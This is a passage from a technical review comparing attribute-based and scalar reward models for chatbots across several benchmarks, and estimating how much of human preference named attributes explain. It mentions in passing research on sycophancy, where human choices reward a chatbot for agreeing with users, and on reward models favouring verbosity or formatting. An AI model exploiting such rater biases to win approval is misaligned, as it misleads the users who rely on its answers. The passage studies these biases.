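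The model that reads both responses scores only 65.8 on Chat Hard, so ArmoRM's gain there needs a different explanation, possibly the source of the labels. GPT-4 chose the correct response in three of Chat Hard's six subsets. Zhilin Wang and colleagues compared their best model with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a scalar model trained partly on GPT-4's judgments. Their model trailed by no more than 2.2 points on the three subsets with human labels, but by 10.8 to 19.2 points on the three with GPT-4 labels. ArmoRM also learned from many GPT-4 ratings, so some of its improvement on Chat Hard may come from predicting GPT-4's preferences. Separate scores for the six subsets would show how much.

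### Training both kinds of output together

Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues did run the missing kind of control, though with smaller models. They trained a scalar model on preference pairs, an attribute model on ratings, and a joint model on both. The joint model has one backbone and two linear outputs, called heads. One head gives an overall score r and the other gives a score r_k for each attribute. Training minimizes the sum of the two usual penalties, each averaged over its own dataset:

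loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) + Σ_k (r_k − rating_k)²

The two datasets don't need to share any prompts or responses. After training, a developer can use the overall score, the average of the attribute scores, or a mixture of the two. The RewardBench scores in the table exclude Prior Sets. In each row, the first dataset supplied the preference pairs and the second supplied the ratings.

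| Base model and data | Attributes, trained alone | Attributes, trained jointly | Scalar, trained alone | Scalar, trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 pairs, UltraFeedback | 50.6 | 63.6 | 68.2 | 72.8 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 pairs, HelpSteer2 | 55.8 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 pairs, UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 80.7 | 76.3 | 79.8 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 pairs, HelpSteer2 | 66.0 | 79.9 | 68.5 | 77.8 |

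With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, the attribute models trained alone score 8 to 18 points below the scalar models, and one of them is no better than guessing. With the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, the gap is 2.5 points in one setting and zero in the other. After joint training, Mistral's attribute scores are slightly more accurate than its overall score. The accuracy lost by using a list therefore depends on the underlying language model and on what else that model learns.

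Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues blame the weakness of attribute models on a lack of good ratings. HelpSteer2 has human ratings for only about 20,000 responses, because collecting them required several layers of checking. UltraFeedback has far more ratings, but they come from GPT-4. The researchers argue that quality matters more than quantity, and point out that Gemma does better with HelpSteer2's ratings than with UltraFeedback's. But their Mistral model scores 76.3 with UltraFeedback and only 66.0 with HelpSteer2. A shortage of ratings may explain why attribute models are weak, but these results don't show which kind of rating is lacking.

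The method of combining attribute scores also affects accuracy. The joint models in the table average their attribute scores with equal weights, so a high verbosity score raises the reward. The researchers also trained a gate like ArmoRM's for the Mistral model, using the same 40,000 pairs and the HelpSteer2 ratings, and the model's score rose from 79.9 to 89.0. The five attributes were the same in both cases, so some of the errors behind the lower score came from the averaging rather than the list. However, the gate learned its weights from overall choices, so some of the nine-point gain may reflect holistic judgment.

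A larger version of the joint model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, scores 90.4 with a gate. ArmoRM also scores 90.4 in this comparison, but it used about 16 times as much data. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model trained on the same 80,000 preference pairs as the joint model, has a published score of 93.1. Different teams trained these two models with different recipes, so the 2.7-point gap doesn't isolate how much decomposition lowers the score. It does suggest that a model can match ArmoRM and still score below the best scalar models.

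### Why joint training helps, and what it does to unfamiliar data

Joint training gives a model more data, which could explain the improvement by itself. To check, the team derived the preference pairs from the attribute ratings, so that neither head received new judgments. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and UltraFeedback, joint training raised the scalar model's score from 52.9 to 56.4 and the attribute model's from 50.0 to 56.3. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning two tasks together, but the test is weak because all four scores are close to 50%.

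The theoretical argument is that both tasks carry information about the same backbone, so training on both pins down its parameters more precisely. The researchers also prove a link between the two kinds of score:

average attribute score ≥ c × overall score − ε

Here c and ε are constants that depend on the data and the model. The bound guarantees that a response with a very high overall score has a reasonable average across the attributes. But the proof assumes that the attribute ratings, taken together, rise with overall preference, so it can't be used to show that they do. And if ε is larger than the differences between typical responses, the bound doesn't determine which of two responses has the better attributes.

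On unfamiliar data, learning attributes helped the scalar head. The team trained Gemma 2B on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preferences, and on attribute ratings from HelpSteer2. On new pairs from Unified-Feedback, accuracy rose from 72.1% for an ordinary scalar model to 76.0% for one trained jointly on preferences and ratings. On HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from a different source, it rose from 73.4% to 83.2%. On MT-Bench, a set of judgments about chatbot conversations, it rose from 71.2% to 73.4%, slightly below the 73.7% of an ensemble of three scalar models. Because these figures are for the overall score, not the attribute scores, they are evidence that attribute ratings can improve a scalar model, but not that the ratings can replace it.

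The researchers then tested the robustness of the reward models by using each one to pick the best of up to 405 responses to prompts from a different source than the training data. A larger scalar model served as the ground truth for judging the picks. The jointly trained model's picks kept improving as the number of responses grew. When the researchers instead trained a scalar model and an attribute model separately and averaged their scores, the picks were worse than those of the scalar model alone, so adding a poor attribute model can do harm.

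The team also used reinforcement learning to train one chatbot with the jointly trained scalar head and another with an ordinary scalar model. With the smaller set of preference pairs, GPT-4o preferred the first chatbot's responses 75.7% of the time and the second's 23.8% of the time. The team attributes the gap to the ordinary model rewarding complexity and verbosity while the other qualities declined. But they measured those qualities with their own joint model's attribute scores, so the measurement isn't independent of the method it supports.

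There is better evidence of noise in the attribute scores. RM-Bench varies the style of responses separately from their correctness. In its "normal" pairs, both responses have the same style, so their verbosity and complexity scores should be about equal. For an attribute model trained on HelpSteer2 alone, the average differences were small, but the complexity difference had a variance of 1.29 across pairs, compared with 0.83 for helpfulness. Random errors in an irrelevant score could therefore outweigh the scores that mattered. Joint training reduced the variance to 0.11 for complexity and 0.62 for helpfulness. Noise can lower an attribute model's accuracy even if its list is complete, because each extra score adds its own errors to the sum.

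Explicit penalties for style also reduce accuracy on some pairs. On RM-Bench's "easy" pairs, where the right response is the more detailed one, ArmoRM scores 82.5% and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scores 89.0%. On the "hard" pairs, where the right response is the concise one, ArmoRM scores 50.1% and Skywork scores 46.6%.

### Results on RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 is harder than RewardBench, and models score about 20 points lower on average. It is also less precise for comparing two models. Three of its six equally weighted categories have fewer than 200 items, so a score near 74 has a standard error of roughly 1.2 points, twice that of RewardBench.

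*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 66.5 for ArmoRM. Newer scalar models of the same size do better. Malik and colleagues trained several from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the Tulu collection of preference pairs, on another collection from the company Skywork, and on both combined. The models' scores varied considerably with the training data.

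| Category | ArmoRM | Scalar, Tulu data | Scalar, Skywork data | Scalar, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 65.7 | 75.4 | 62.5 | 74.3 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 41.9 | 45.0 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Math | 66.1 | 63.9 | 66.7 | 61.7 |
| Safety | 82.2 | 86.7 | 92.0 | 89.6 |
| Focus | 76.6 | 76.2 | 92.3 | 90.7 |
| Ties | 66.3 | 69.1 | 71.1 | 76.4 |
| Average | 66.5 | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |

ArmoRM scores 6.3 points below the scalar model trained on both Tulu and Skywork data. Its largest deficit is in Focus, where responses must stay on the question. But the scalar model trained only on Tulu data has almost the same Focus score as ArmoRM, and Skywork data adds about 16 points without any change in design. In Factuality, a scalar model's score changes by 13 points depending on which of the two collections it is trained on. ArmoRM's age and training data could account for most of its deficit.

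Comparisons between models of similar origin give mixed results. Shuyi Zhang and colleagues classify the QRM family of reward models, like ArmoRM, as multidimensional. The QRM model based on Gemma 2 27B scores 76.7, while two Skywork scalar models with the same base score 75.8 and 75.3. At 8 billion parameters, QRM scores 70.7 and a Skywork scalar model scores 71.8. Each gap is about as large as the standard error of a single score.

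The highest score in Malik and colleagues' published results is 84.1, from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, another scalar model with 8 billion parameters. It beats the best QRM model, which is more than three times as large, by more than seven points. The difference in accuracy is real, but Skywork also changed its training data, and there is no attribute model trained on the same data for comparison.

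Small differences in score may not matter much for training chatbots. Malik and colleagues trained copies of the same chatbot with nine reward models from the chatbot's own family of language models. The reward models scored from about 50 to 69 on RewardBench 2, but the resulting chatbots averaged between 59.5 and 60.7 across nine tasks. Chatbots trained with reward models from a different family did worse, even though those reward models had the highest benchmark scores. A developer who gives up a point of accuracy for a readable list of attributes may therefore get an equally good chatbot, provided that other conditions, such as a shared model family, are right.

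### Features that get their names after training

Shuyi Zhang and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to make the reward readable, instead of choosing attributes and collecting ratings. This small network rewrites a language model's internal representation as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given text. For Llama 3 8B, the list has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 can be active at once. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct the original representation from those few active features, which tends to make each one respond to a recognizable theme.

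The team inserted the autoencoder halfway through the language model and discarded the later layers. As in HelpSteer2, the reward is a sum with fixed weights, but it adds feature strengths instead of predicted ratings. The researchers kept the autoencoder frozen and trained the weights and the remaining layers of the language model on 80,000 preference pairs from Skywork, using the Bradley-Terry formula. The resulting model, SARM, needs no attribute ratings.

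The version of SARM based on Llama 3 8B scores 73.6 on RewardBench 2. A scalar model that Skywork trained on the same data, with nearly twice as many parameters, scores 71.8. Shuyi Zhang and colleagues conclude that interpretability did not reduce performance. The scores support that conclusion for this model, but they don't show that sparse features improve accuracy, because the 1.8-point gap could easily be due to chance. An earlier version of the same Skywork model scores 73.1. Two smaller versions of SARM, based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, score 64.2 and 62.5.

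When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4. The features the autoencoder had found in ordinary text evidently helped predict preferences, beyond any benefit from the extra parameters.

SARM's features have no names after training. The team ran the trained model on new responses, collected the passages that activated each feature, and asked GPT-4o to describe what they had in common. GPT-4o labeled one feature with a positive weight "ethical considerations". The passages that activate it include a warning never to ask for sensitive information by email, which fits the label, and a routine offer to answer further questions, which doesn't. Many features have no description because they rarely or never activate.

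The names therefore summarize what the model already does. SARM starts from overall choices rather than a list and finds whatever features help predict them, so it can use qualities that no researcher thought to list. Its results show that a reward can be a sum of separate parts without much loss of accuracy, but not that a short list of attributes named beforehand would do as well.

The features have some causal effect on the rewards. The team found the feature most associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. Rewards for the correct responses to safety prompts rose, while rewards for the other responses hardly changed. A developer could use this method to adjust a reward model without retraining it, although the test measured only the change in rewards, not whether the model then chose better responses.

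### From correct answers to open-ended choices

Attribute-based and single-score models would be expected to score nearly the same on RewardBench even if the attribute list missed a good deal of human preference, because Lambert and colleagues built comparisons around verifiable faults, such as bugs, that a correctness score can register. In a hypothetical test, 90% of the items have a correct answer and 10% ask for something like a wedding toast. Both models get 95% of the items with a correct answer right. The attribute model gets only 52% of the toasts right because its list has no entry for warmth or humor, while the single-score model gets 65%. Their overall scores are 90.7% and 92.0%. On a benchmark the size of RewardBench, that 1.3-point gap could be mistaken for chance, even though the attribute model is barely better than guessing on toasts.

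RewardBench 2 goes further in removing holistic judgments. For each item in Precise Instruction Following, Malik and colleagues took all four responses from the same language model to keep their general quality similar, because it is unclear whether a poor response that obeys a constraint is better than an excellent one that breaks it. This is a sensible way to get reliable labels, but an aggregation rule has to resolve such trade-offs. They also dropped constraints that badly damaged response quality and left subjective questions out of the Safety category.

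The human-vote test in Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which uses votes from the website Chatbot Arena, comes closer to open-ended choice. Its correlation of 0.89 with RewardBench 2 overstates how closely the two tests agree, because three of the 17 reward models compared are controls that Malik and colleagues trained on reversed preferences. Among the other 14, the correlation is about 0.46, and it falls to about 0.14 if the next weakest model is also left out.

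Two of these models score 60.0 and 69.5 on RewardBench 2, but both predict 63.5% of the human votes. Across the 14 models, RewardBench 2 scores range from 49.8 to 72.6, while accuracy on the votes ranges only from 59.5% to 63.5%. RewardBench 2 can separate a working reward model from a broken one, but among working models it gives little indication of which will best predict what people choose. This may be partly because noisy votes leave little room for any model to stand out. All 17 models are scalar, so the results don't show how an attribute model would do on the same votes.

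Short attribute lists compare less favorably on Prior Sets, which compares models directly on older human choices, than they do in the overall scores. The 340-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model has the highest overall score in Haoxiang Wang and colleagues' comparison, at 89.3, but gets 67.4% on Prior Sets, and the 70-billion-parameter version gets 66.5%. The 8-billion-parameter scalar model that supplied ArmoRM's backbone gets 74.9%, and GPT-4 Turbo, prompted to act as a judge, gets 70.9%.

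HelpSteer2's five attributes may be missing something that the people behind those older datasets cared about. Another possible explanation is the training data. The HelpSteer2 models learned from one group of annotators with detailed guidelines, while a model trained on older preference datasets can pick up the habits of their labelers. A scalar model trained only on HelpSteer2's choices would help distinguish between these explanations, but Zhilin Wang and colleagues did not test theirs on Prior Sets.

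ArmoRM scores 74.3% on Prior Sets, almost as high as its backbone. This could mean that 19 attributes and a flexible gate can recover what five attributes miss. But the attribute scores are computed from a backbone that had already learned to predict overall choices, so ArmoRM may have kept the backbone's accuracy because information about those choices leaked into the scores.

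## How much of recorded preference named attributes predict

To measure how much of people's open-ended choices a list of attributes captures, researchers need records of those choices and a realistic maximum to compare the attribute model with. That maximum is below perfect prediction because people disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves.

### Why the ceiling is another model

The explained share is the attribute model's gain over guessing, divided by the gain of an unrestricted model on the same data:

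explained share = (AUC of attribute model − 0.5) / (AUC of unrestricted model − 0.5)

The unrestricted model is usually a scalar reward model trained on the same preference pairs. It can use anything in the text, not just the named attributes, so its AUC estimates how well any model could predict the choices.

Suppose that in every pair, 70% of people would choose one reply and 30% the other. A model that always identified the more popular reply would still be right only 70% of the time, and its AUC would be 0.70. An attribute model with an AUC of 0.65 achieves 30% of the possible improvement from guessing (0.50) to perfect prediction (1.00), but 75% of the improvement that any model could achieve on these pairs. Flaws in the list, the scores or the aggregation rule can account for only the remaining 25%.

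Real annotators disagree at least this much. For HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five people compared the same two responses under the same guidelines, each using a six-level scale that ran from the first response being "much better" to the second being "much better". Zhilin Wang and colleagues measured their agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes opposite strong preferences far more than opposite slight ones. It was 0.489 on the raw preferences, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

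The team then kept the three most similar judgments for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were more than two points apart. Kappa rose to 0.843. Dropping the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. Almost any model would look more accurate on the cleaned pairs. The explained share is less sensitive to this cleaning, because both AUCs rise. But if people disagreed most about pairs where the preference depended on a subtle, unnamed quality, removing those pairs would make the list look more complete than it is.

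The ceiling is only an estimate. A weak unrestricted model would miss signal and so inflate the share of preference that the named attributes appear to explain, which a stronger model would lower.

### Features discovered in people's choices

Movva and colleagues provide the most direct measurement of how much of recorded preference named attributes predict. They used seven datasets: votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Reddit comments, PKU-SafeRLHF and the preference data behind the Tulu 3 language model. They removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions.

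Their method first uses an OpenAI embedding model to turn each response into 1,536 numbers that summarize its meaning. Subtracting response B's numbers from response A's describes how the two differ, but in a form that people can't read. A sparse autoencoder then rewrites the difference as 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A feature's value is positive when response A has more of some quality and negative when response B does. The researchers trained a separate autoencoder on each dataset.

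At this stage the features have no names. For each one, the researchers showed GPT-5 five pairs of responses in which the feature was strongly active and asked what distinguished the responses in each pair. They repeated this with different examples to get five candidate descriptions. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then read 300 new pairs and judged which response fitted each description better. The researchers kept the description whose judgments correlated best with the feature's values, and discarded the feature if the correlation wasn't statistically significant. On average, they kept about 20 of the 32 features per dataset.

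The researchers fitted a logistic regression to predict people's choices from the feature values. As the ceiling, they used a scalar reward model trained from the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. An 8-billion-parameter model was generally no better. On Community Alignment, for example, it predicted 68.7% of choices correctly, compared with 68.6% for the smaller model. The table gives the AUCs for five of the datasets and the shares calculated from them. The text embeddings column shows results for a regression on all 1,536 differences.

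| Dataset | AUC, features | AUC, text embeddings | AUC, reward model | Share of embeddings' gain | Explained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 94% | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 98% | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 89% | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 80% | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 59% | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 84% | 67% |

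Movva and colleagues report that the features achieve 67% of the reward model's gain and 84% of the embeddings' gain. Both figures are averages of shares calculated separately for each dataset. Applying the formula to the average AUCs, 0.672 for the features and 0.766 for the reward model, gives 65% rather than 67%. This difference is unimportant because the share ranges from 30% to 93% across datasets.

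A high share can also reflect a low ceiling. On LMArena, the features leave little unexplained partly because the reward model reaches only 0.716. On Reddit, the researchers kept only pairs in which the preferred comment had at least 10 upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. Such clear winners are easier to predict, which probably helps explain why Reddit has the highest ceiling.

The regression on the full embeddings, which has no names and no limit of 32 features, achieves only 77% of the reward model's gain on average. That accounts for about 23 of the 33 missing percentage points, and the other 10 are lost when the embeddings are compressed into features. Using up to 128 features did not improve the predictions.

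Movva and colleagues suggest that the gap may partly reflect whether a response is correct for its particular prompt. They computed the features from the responses alone, and text embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness anyway. When they let a regression on the embeddings account for how the prompt and response relate, its AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674, though the average gain across datasets was less than 0.01. Correctness and relevance to the prompt are easy to name, so much of the missing third may consist of qualities that people can name but this method can't detect.

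On the other hand, the names alone might explain less than 67%. The regression used the features' numerical values, which the descriptions fit only loosely. When GPT-5-mini judged new pairs by the descriptions, its judgments had an average correlation of 0.33 with the feature values. Three outside researchers reviewed 47 of the most predictive features and found them all easy to interpret, but a clear name can still leave out much of what a feature measures. A reward model that scored responses on the descriptions would lose any information in the values that the descriptions don't capture.

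### From discovered features to a fixed list

Unlike Movva and colleagues, a developer who fixes a list in advance can't tailor it to the choices it will have to predict. Some of the features the researchers found would be hard to anticipate. In Community Alignment, a response that emphasized sustainability was 34 percentage points less likely to win. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely reason. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. One user had asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response recommended renting or thrift shopping.

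In this case a fixed list might do better than the discovered feature. An attribute called "relevance" would penalize the response about thrift shopping without penalizing a good answer to a question about recycling. The narrower feature predicts choices in this dataset but isn't the reason for them, so a reward model that learned it could score responses to other prompts incorrectly.

Broad names lose detail, however. Movva and colleagues compared their features with those from Inverse Constitutional AI, a method that prompts a language model to propose general principles behind people's choices. They took the top 10 items from each method on each of five datasets. After controlling for response length and the method's other items, 43 of the 50 features had a statistically significant relationship with the choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles did not include LMArena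 users' preference for headings, lists and bold text, although this formatting raised a response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points.

Even well-chosen attributes may need different weights in each dataset. Flippant jokes make a response more likely to win on Reddit and LMArena but less likely to win in HH-RLHF. LMArena users also vote heavily against refusals, and Movva and colleagues reversed that preference in some of the data to make reward models safer. If a developer pools these datasets and fits one weight per attribute, a quality that matters to nearly everyone may get a weight near zero.

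An earlier study got much closer to its ceiling with a list that did not come from the data. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied whether people's choices reward chatbots for agreeing with them. They prompted GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, including truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. Each feature was scored +1, 0 or −1, depending on which response had more of it. A logistic regression on these scores, with a prior that pulled weak effects toward zero, predicted 71.3% of the choices in held-out pairs. A 52-billion-parameter scalar model trained on the same data predicted about 72%.

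Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so the predictive accuracy came from many small effects.

If accuracy replaces AUC in the formula, Sharma and colleagues' list has an explained share of about 97%. Movva and colleagues found only 30% on HH-RLHF, but differences between the studies may explain the gap. Sharma and colleagues used only the helpfulness data and kept questions with correct answers. They took their ceiling from a 2022 paper, whereas Movva and colleagues trained a newer model on their own selection of pairs.

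The scoring method probably matters most. GPT-4 could read the prompt and both responses, so it could judge whether an answer was true or matched what the user believed. The embedding features had no access to the prompt. GPT-4's feature values might also have reflected a general impression of which response was better, as with the GPT-3.5 ratings that Go and colleagues used.

### Predicting the choices of LLM judges

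The largest test of a fixed list uses LLM judges (language models prompted to grade or compare responses) instead of people. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets to 21 judges with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. Each judge chose the better response in each pair and, in separate prompts, chose the response with more of each of 87 attributes, such as factual accuracy, verbosity, warmth, humor and moralizing.

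Language models often favor a response because of its position in the prompt, so the researchers asked every attribute question twice, with the responses in both orders, for a total of 182.7 million prompts. An attribute's value was +1 or −1 if a judge gave the same answer both times, and 0 otherwise.

For each judge, the researchers fitted a logistic regression from these 87 values to the judge's overall choices. They left out the two smallest judges, which picked the second response about 80% of the time when comparing attributes. For the other 19, the regressions predicted 82.2% of choices in held-out pairs, ranging from 71.8% to 87.0% across judges.

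A judge might credit its overall favorite with every good quality, as HelpSteer's annotators may have done. To see how far the accuracy depended on each judge's own scores, Cao and colleagues replaced them with the majority view of all 19 judges and refitted the regressions. Average accuracy hardly changed, at 82.0%. If such favoritism were the main reason for the accuracy, a judge's own scores should have done clearly better than the majority's. The test can't rule favoritism out completely, because a majority view is also less noisy, which could hide a small loss. It also can't detect a general impression that all the judges share.

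The highest accuracy possible on these comparisons is unknown. Each judge made its overall choice only once per pair, with the responses in one order, so there is no measure of how often it would contradict itself. The unpredicted 18% could come from a quality missing from the list, a trade-off that a weighted sum can't express, or the judge's sensitivity to the order of the responses.

### Reweighting compared with fine-tuning

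Cao and colleagues next tried to predict the labels that came with the 17 datasets. Nine have human preference labels, two have labels from AI systems, and six are benchmarks. They kept each judge's attribute scores and learned a new set of 87 weights for each dataset from three quarters of its labeled pairs. On the remaining pairs, the weighted scores agreed with the labels 71.97% of the time on average, compared with 66.48% for the judges' original overall choices, and agreement rose for all 21 judges.

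RM-Bench accounts for a large part of this gain. In the pairs that Cao and colleagues took from it, the right response was always plain and the wrong one elaborately formatted, so the new weights could identify the right response from formatting alone. Agreement on these pairs rose from 65% to 94%. Without RM-Bench, the average gain falls from 5.5 points to 4.0.

Agreement with human choices rose from 58.1% to 66.9% on Reddit comments and from 60.2% to 63.5% on HH-RLHF, but hardly changed on HelpSteer2. The best judge reached 67.9% on HH-RLHF, below the 71.3% that Sharma and colleagues achieved with 23 features. The samples differ, so this doesn't show that the longer list is worse, but it is a reason not to treat 71.3% as typical. On the human votes in PPE, Cao and colleagues averaged 65.8% agreement, compared with at most 63.5% for the scalar models that Malik and colleagues trained. However,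 Cao and colleagues had fitted their weights to 3,000 votes of the same kind.

The researchers compared reweighting with fine-tuning for four judges. Fine-tuning uses the labels to adjust the language model itself. The table shows percent agreement with the labels across all test pairs. The smaller training set has 256 labels per dataset, or 4,352 in total, and the full set has 35,156.

| Judge | Original choices | Fine-tuned, 256 labels | Reweighted, 256 labels | Fine-tuned, all labels | Reweighted, all labels |
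|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8 | 65.7 | 67.8 | 72.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 73.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8 | 71.0 | 72.5 | 75.7 | 74.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9 | 64.8 | 70.2 | 68.5 | 72.0 |

With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting outperforms fine-tuning for every judge. Cao and colleagues suggest that a label shows which response to prefer but not why, so a small set of labels gives little guidance for fine-tuning. Reweighting has less to learn because the attribute scores already exist. With all the labels, fine-tuning does better for three of the four judges. It can then learn patterns that a weighted sum of 87 fixed scores can't express.

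A fine-tuned judge is an unrestricted model trained on the same labels, so it can serve as a rough ceiling. With accuracy in place of AUC, the explained share is 85% for the Qwen judge with 4 billion parameters, 92% for the one with 9 billion and 95% for the one with 27 billion. These shares are well above the 67% for features from text embeddings, probably in part because the judges can read the prompt and assess correctness. But the RM-Bench pairs and the questions with correct answers inflate the attribute model's results. The ceiling is also unreliable, since the researchers fine-tuned each judge only once. For Llama 4 Scout, the fine-tuned version does worse than the reweighted one, which would make the share more than 100%.

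Most of the 87 attributes added little. Using only the six with the largest weights for each judge and dataset lowered agreement by 0.6 to 1.4 points. When the researchers instead put the same six in the judge's prompt as grading criteria and let the judge weigh them, agreement was lower than with reweighting for three judges and about the same for the fourth. However, the six differed between datasets, and the researchers needed the full list and the labels to find them.

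### When judges agree on the attributes but not the winner

If two judges see the same qualities in two responses but disagree about which is better, the list of attributes seems to have missed something. Cao and colleagues looked for such cases by comparing all 21 judges two at a time. They selected the pairs of responses on which both judges had given consistent answers for at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges picked different winners in 14.5% of these cases, compared with 21.8% when they disagreed on at least one attribute.

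Some of the disagreements behind the 14.5% figure may have causes other than unnamed attributes, so the figure does not measure the size of the unnamed part of preference. The judges may have differed on some of the other named attributes, for which at least one of them gave no consistent answer. Requiring 40 shared attributes instead of 20 lowers the figure to 7.5%, although this also selects a different set of responses, probably ones with more obvious differences. Leaving out the two smallest judges lowers it from 14.5% to about 12%. The scores also record only which response has more of a quality, so two judges can agree that one response is clearer but disagree about how much clearer. Each judge made its overall choice only once, so some disagreements may be due to the order in which the responses were shown.

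Judges can also weigh the same attributes differently. In one pair of responses suggesting home workouts, all 19 of the larger judges rated response B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer on insight rated response A more insightful. Eight judges preferred A and eleven preferred B. Different weights on insight and specificity could explain this split without any unnamed quality.

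Cao and colleagues found such differences in priorities throughout their data. When they fitted every judge's weights using the same majority scores, weights from two halves of one judge's choices matched closely, but the correlation between different judges' weights averaged only 0.575. When they kept each judge's own scores but replaced its weights with those of Qwen3.5-27B, the share of choices that the regressions reproduced fell from 82.2% to 79.9%. A researcher who used one set of weights for all the judges might attribute these extra errors to a missing attribute.

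However, judges can disagree about what the responses are like even on attributes with clear names, such as correctness. When two of the larger judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons for which both had given consistent answers, but only about 22% of comparisons met that condition. If we count only the first answer to each question, judges agreed on attributes no more often than on overall choices. They also agreed least on some of the most influential attributes. Across all 21 judges, pairs that chose different winners agreed only 66% of the time about which final answer was more correct.

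### How differences between raters can look like a missing attribute

In *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Higashi (2026) distinguishes three ways people's preferences can differ, each with different consequences for a list of attributes. People may agree on which end of a scale is better and differ only in how much they care about it. They may disagree about which end is better. Or a person may like or dislike a particular item in a way that its position on the shared scales can't predict.

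Higashi compared models of these three forms on ten datasets, in which about 20,000 people judged faces, artworks, photographs and jokes. For faces, differences in emphasis were enough to predict judgments, and allowing for reactions to particular faces did not improve the predictions. For artworks, preferences for abstract or figurative work varied continuously, and 28% of raters leaned the opposite way from the average. That group was much smaller when a different set of people judged the same artworks, so the form of disagreement depends on the raters as well as on what they judge. None of the datasets contains chatbot responses.

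Chatbot data also shows signs of reversed preferences. In Community Alignment, annotators divided most over whether a response used paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. A model with one weight for everyone will often be wrong about those people, even though it includes the right attribute. When the researchers learned a personal weight for this one feature from 16 of an annotator's conversations, the AUC on that annotator's other choices rose by only about 1%, but this required no additions to the list.

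Such differences can lower the explained share. Neither model receives the annotator's identity, but annotators often write their own prompts, and the unrestricted model can use what a prompt reveals about its author. Suppose professional cooks and beginners make equal use of a recipe chatbot, and each pair of replies contains a brief one and a detailed one. Cooks choose the brief reply 80% of the time, and beginners choose the detailed one just as often. The attribute list includes "level of detail", but the attribute model applies the same weight to it for both groups. The two preferences cancel out, so the attribute model does no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.5.

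The unrestricted model learns from the prompts that people who ask about "reducing a fond" want short answers and people who ask how to boil an egg want long ones, and its AUC reaches 0.8. The explained share is zero even though the list includes length, the only quality that mattered. Giving the cooks and the beginners separate weights, or using a gating network, would close the whole gap without a new attribute.

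If personal or prompt-specific weights remove the prediction errors, the list had the right attributes and the aggregation rule was too rigid. If the errors remain, and different people make the same unexpected choices, the list probably lacks something they share. Telling these cases apart requires many choices from each person, which most preference datasets don't have. It might be easier if people differ on a limited number of nameable preferences. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) reports that a fairly small set encodes much of the variation between people, and that the same set works across topics.

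The limited direct evidence from people suggests that they, too, can agree about a response's attributes but disagree about which response is better. Cao and colleagues had seven people judge 21 pairs of responses on which the LLM judges were divided. Any two people agreed on which response was better 57.6% of the time, and on which had more of a particular attribute 92.8% of the time. The researchers hand-picked pairs whose differences were easy to see and asked about only two or three attributes per pair, so agreement on ordinary responses is probably lower.

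## Longer lists and lists written for each prompt

A list of attributes may predict choices poorly because part of the preference is impossible to name, or because that part is easy to name only after reading the prompt. Developers have tried adding attributes to the fixed list and having a language model write a rubric for each prompt. A rubric is a list of criteria for grading a response, often written as yes-or-no questions. If either method recovers most of the lost accuracy, the problem was the particular list rather than the practice of naming attributes.

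### One request under two kinds of list

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a text message to a neighbor whose dog barks at night. The user adds that the neighbor has been kind and that they don't want to fall out with her. Reply A asks her to keep the dog quiet at night and thanks her for being a good neighbor. Reply B makes the same request, cites the town's noise ordinance and says the sender would rather not file a complaint. Both replies are clear and equally long.

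A fixed list might consist of HelpSteer2's four narrower attributes, with the weights from its 70-billion-parameter model. Both replies score 4 for correctness, 4 for coherence and 1 for verbosity. B scores 2 for complexity because of its legal language, while A scores 1, so B wins by 5.70 to 5.15. A rubric written for this prompt could reverse the result.

| Criterion | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
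| Asks her to keep the dog quiet at night | Yes | Yes |
| Is short enough to send as a text | Yes | Yes |
| Acknowledges her kindness | Yes | No |
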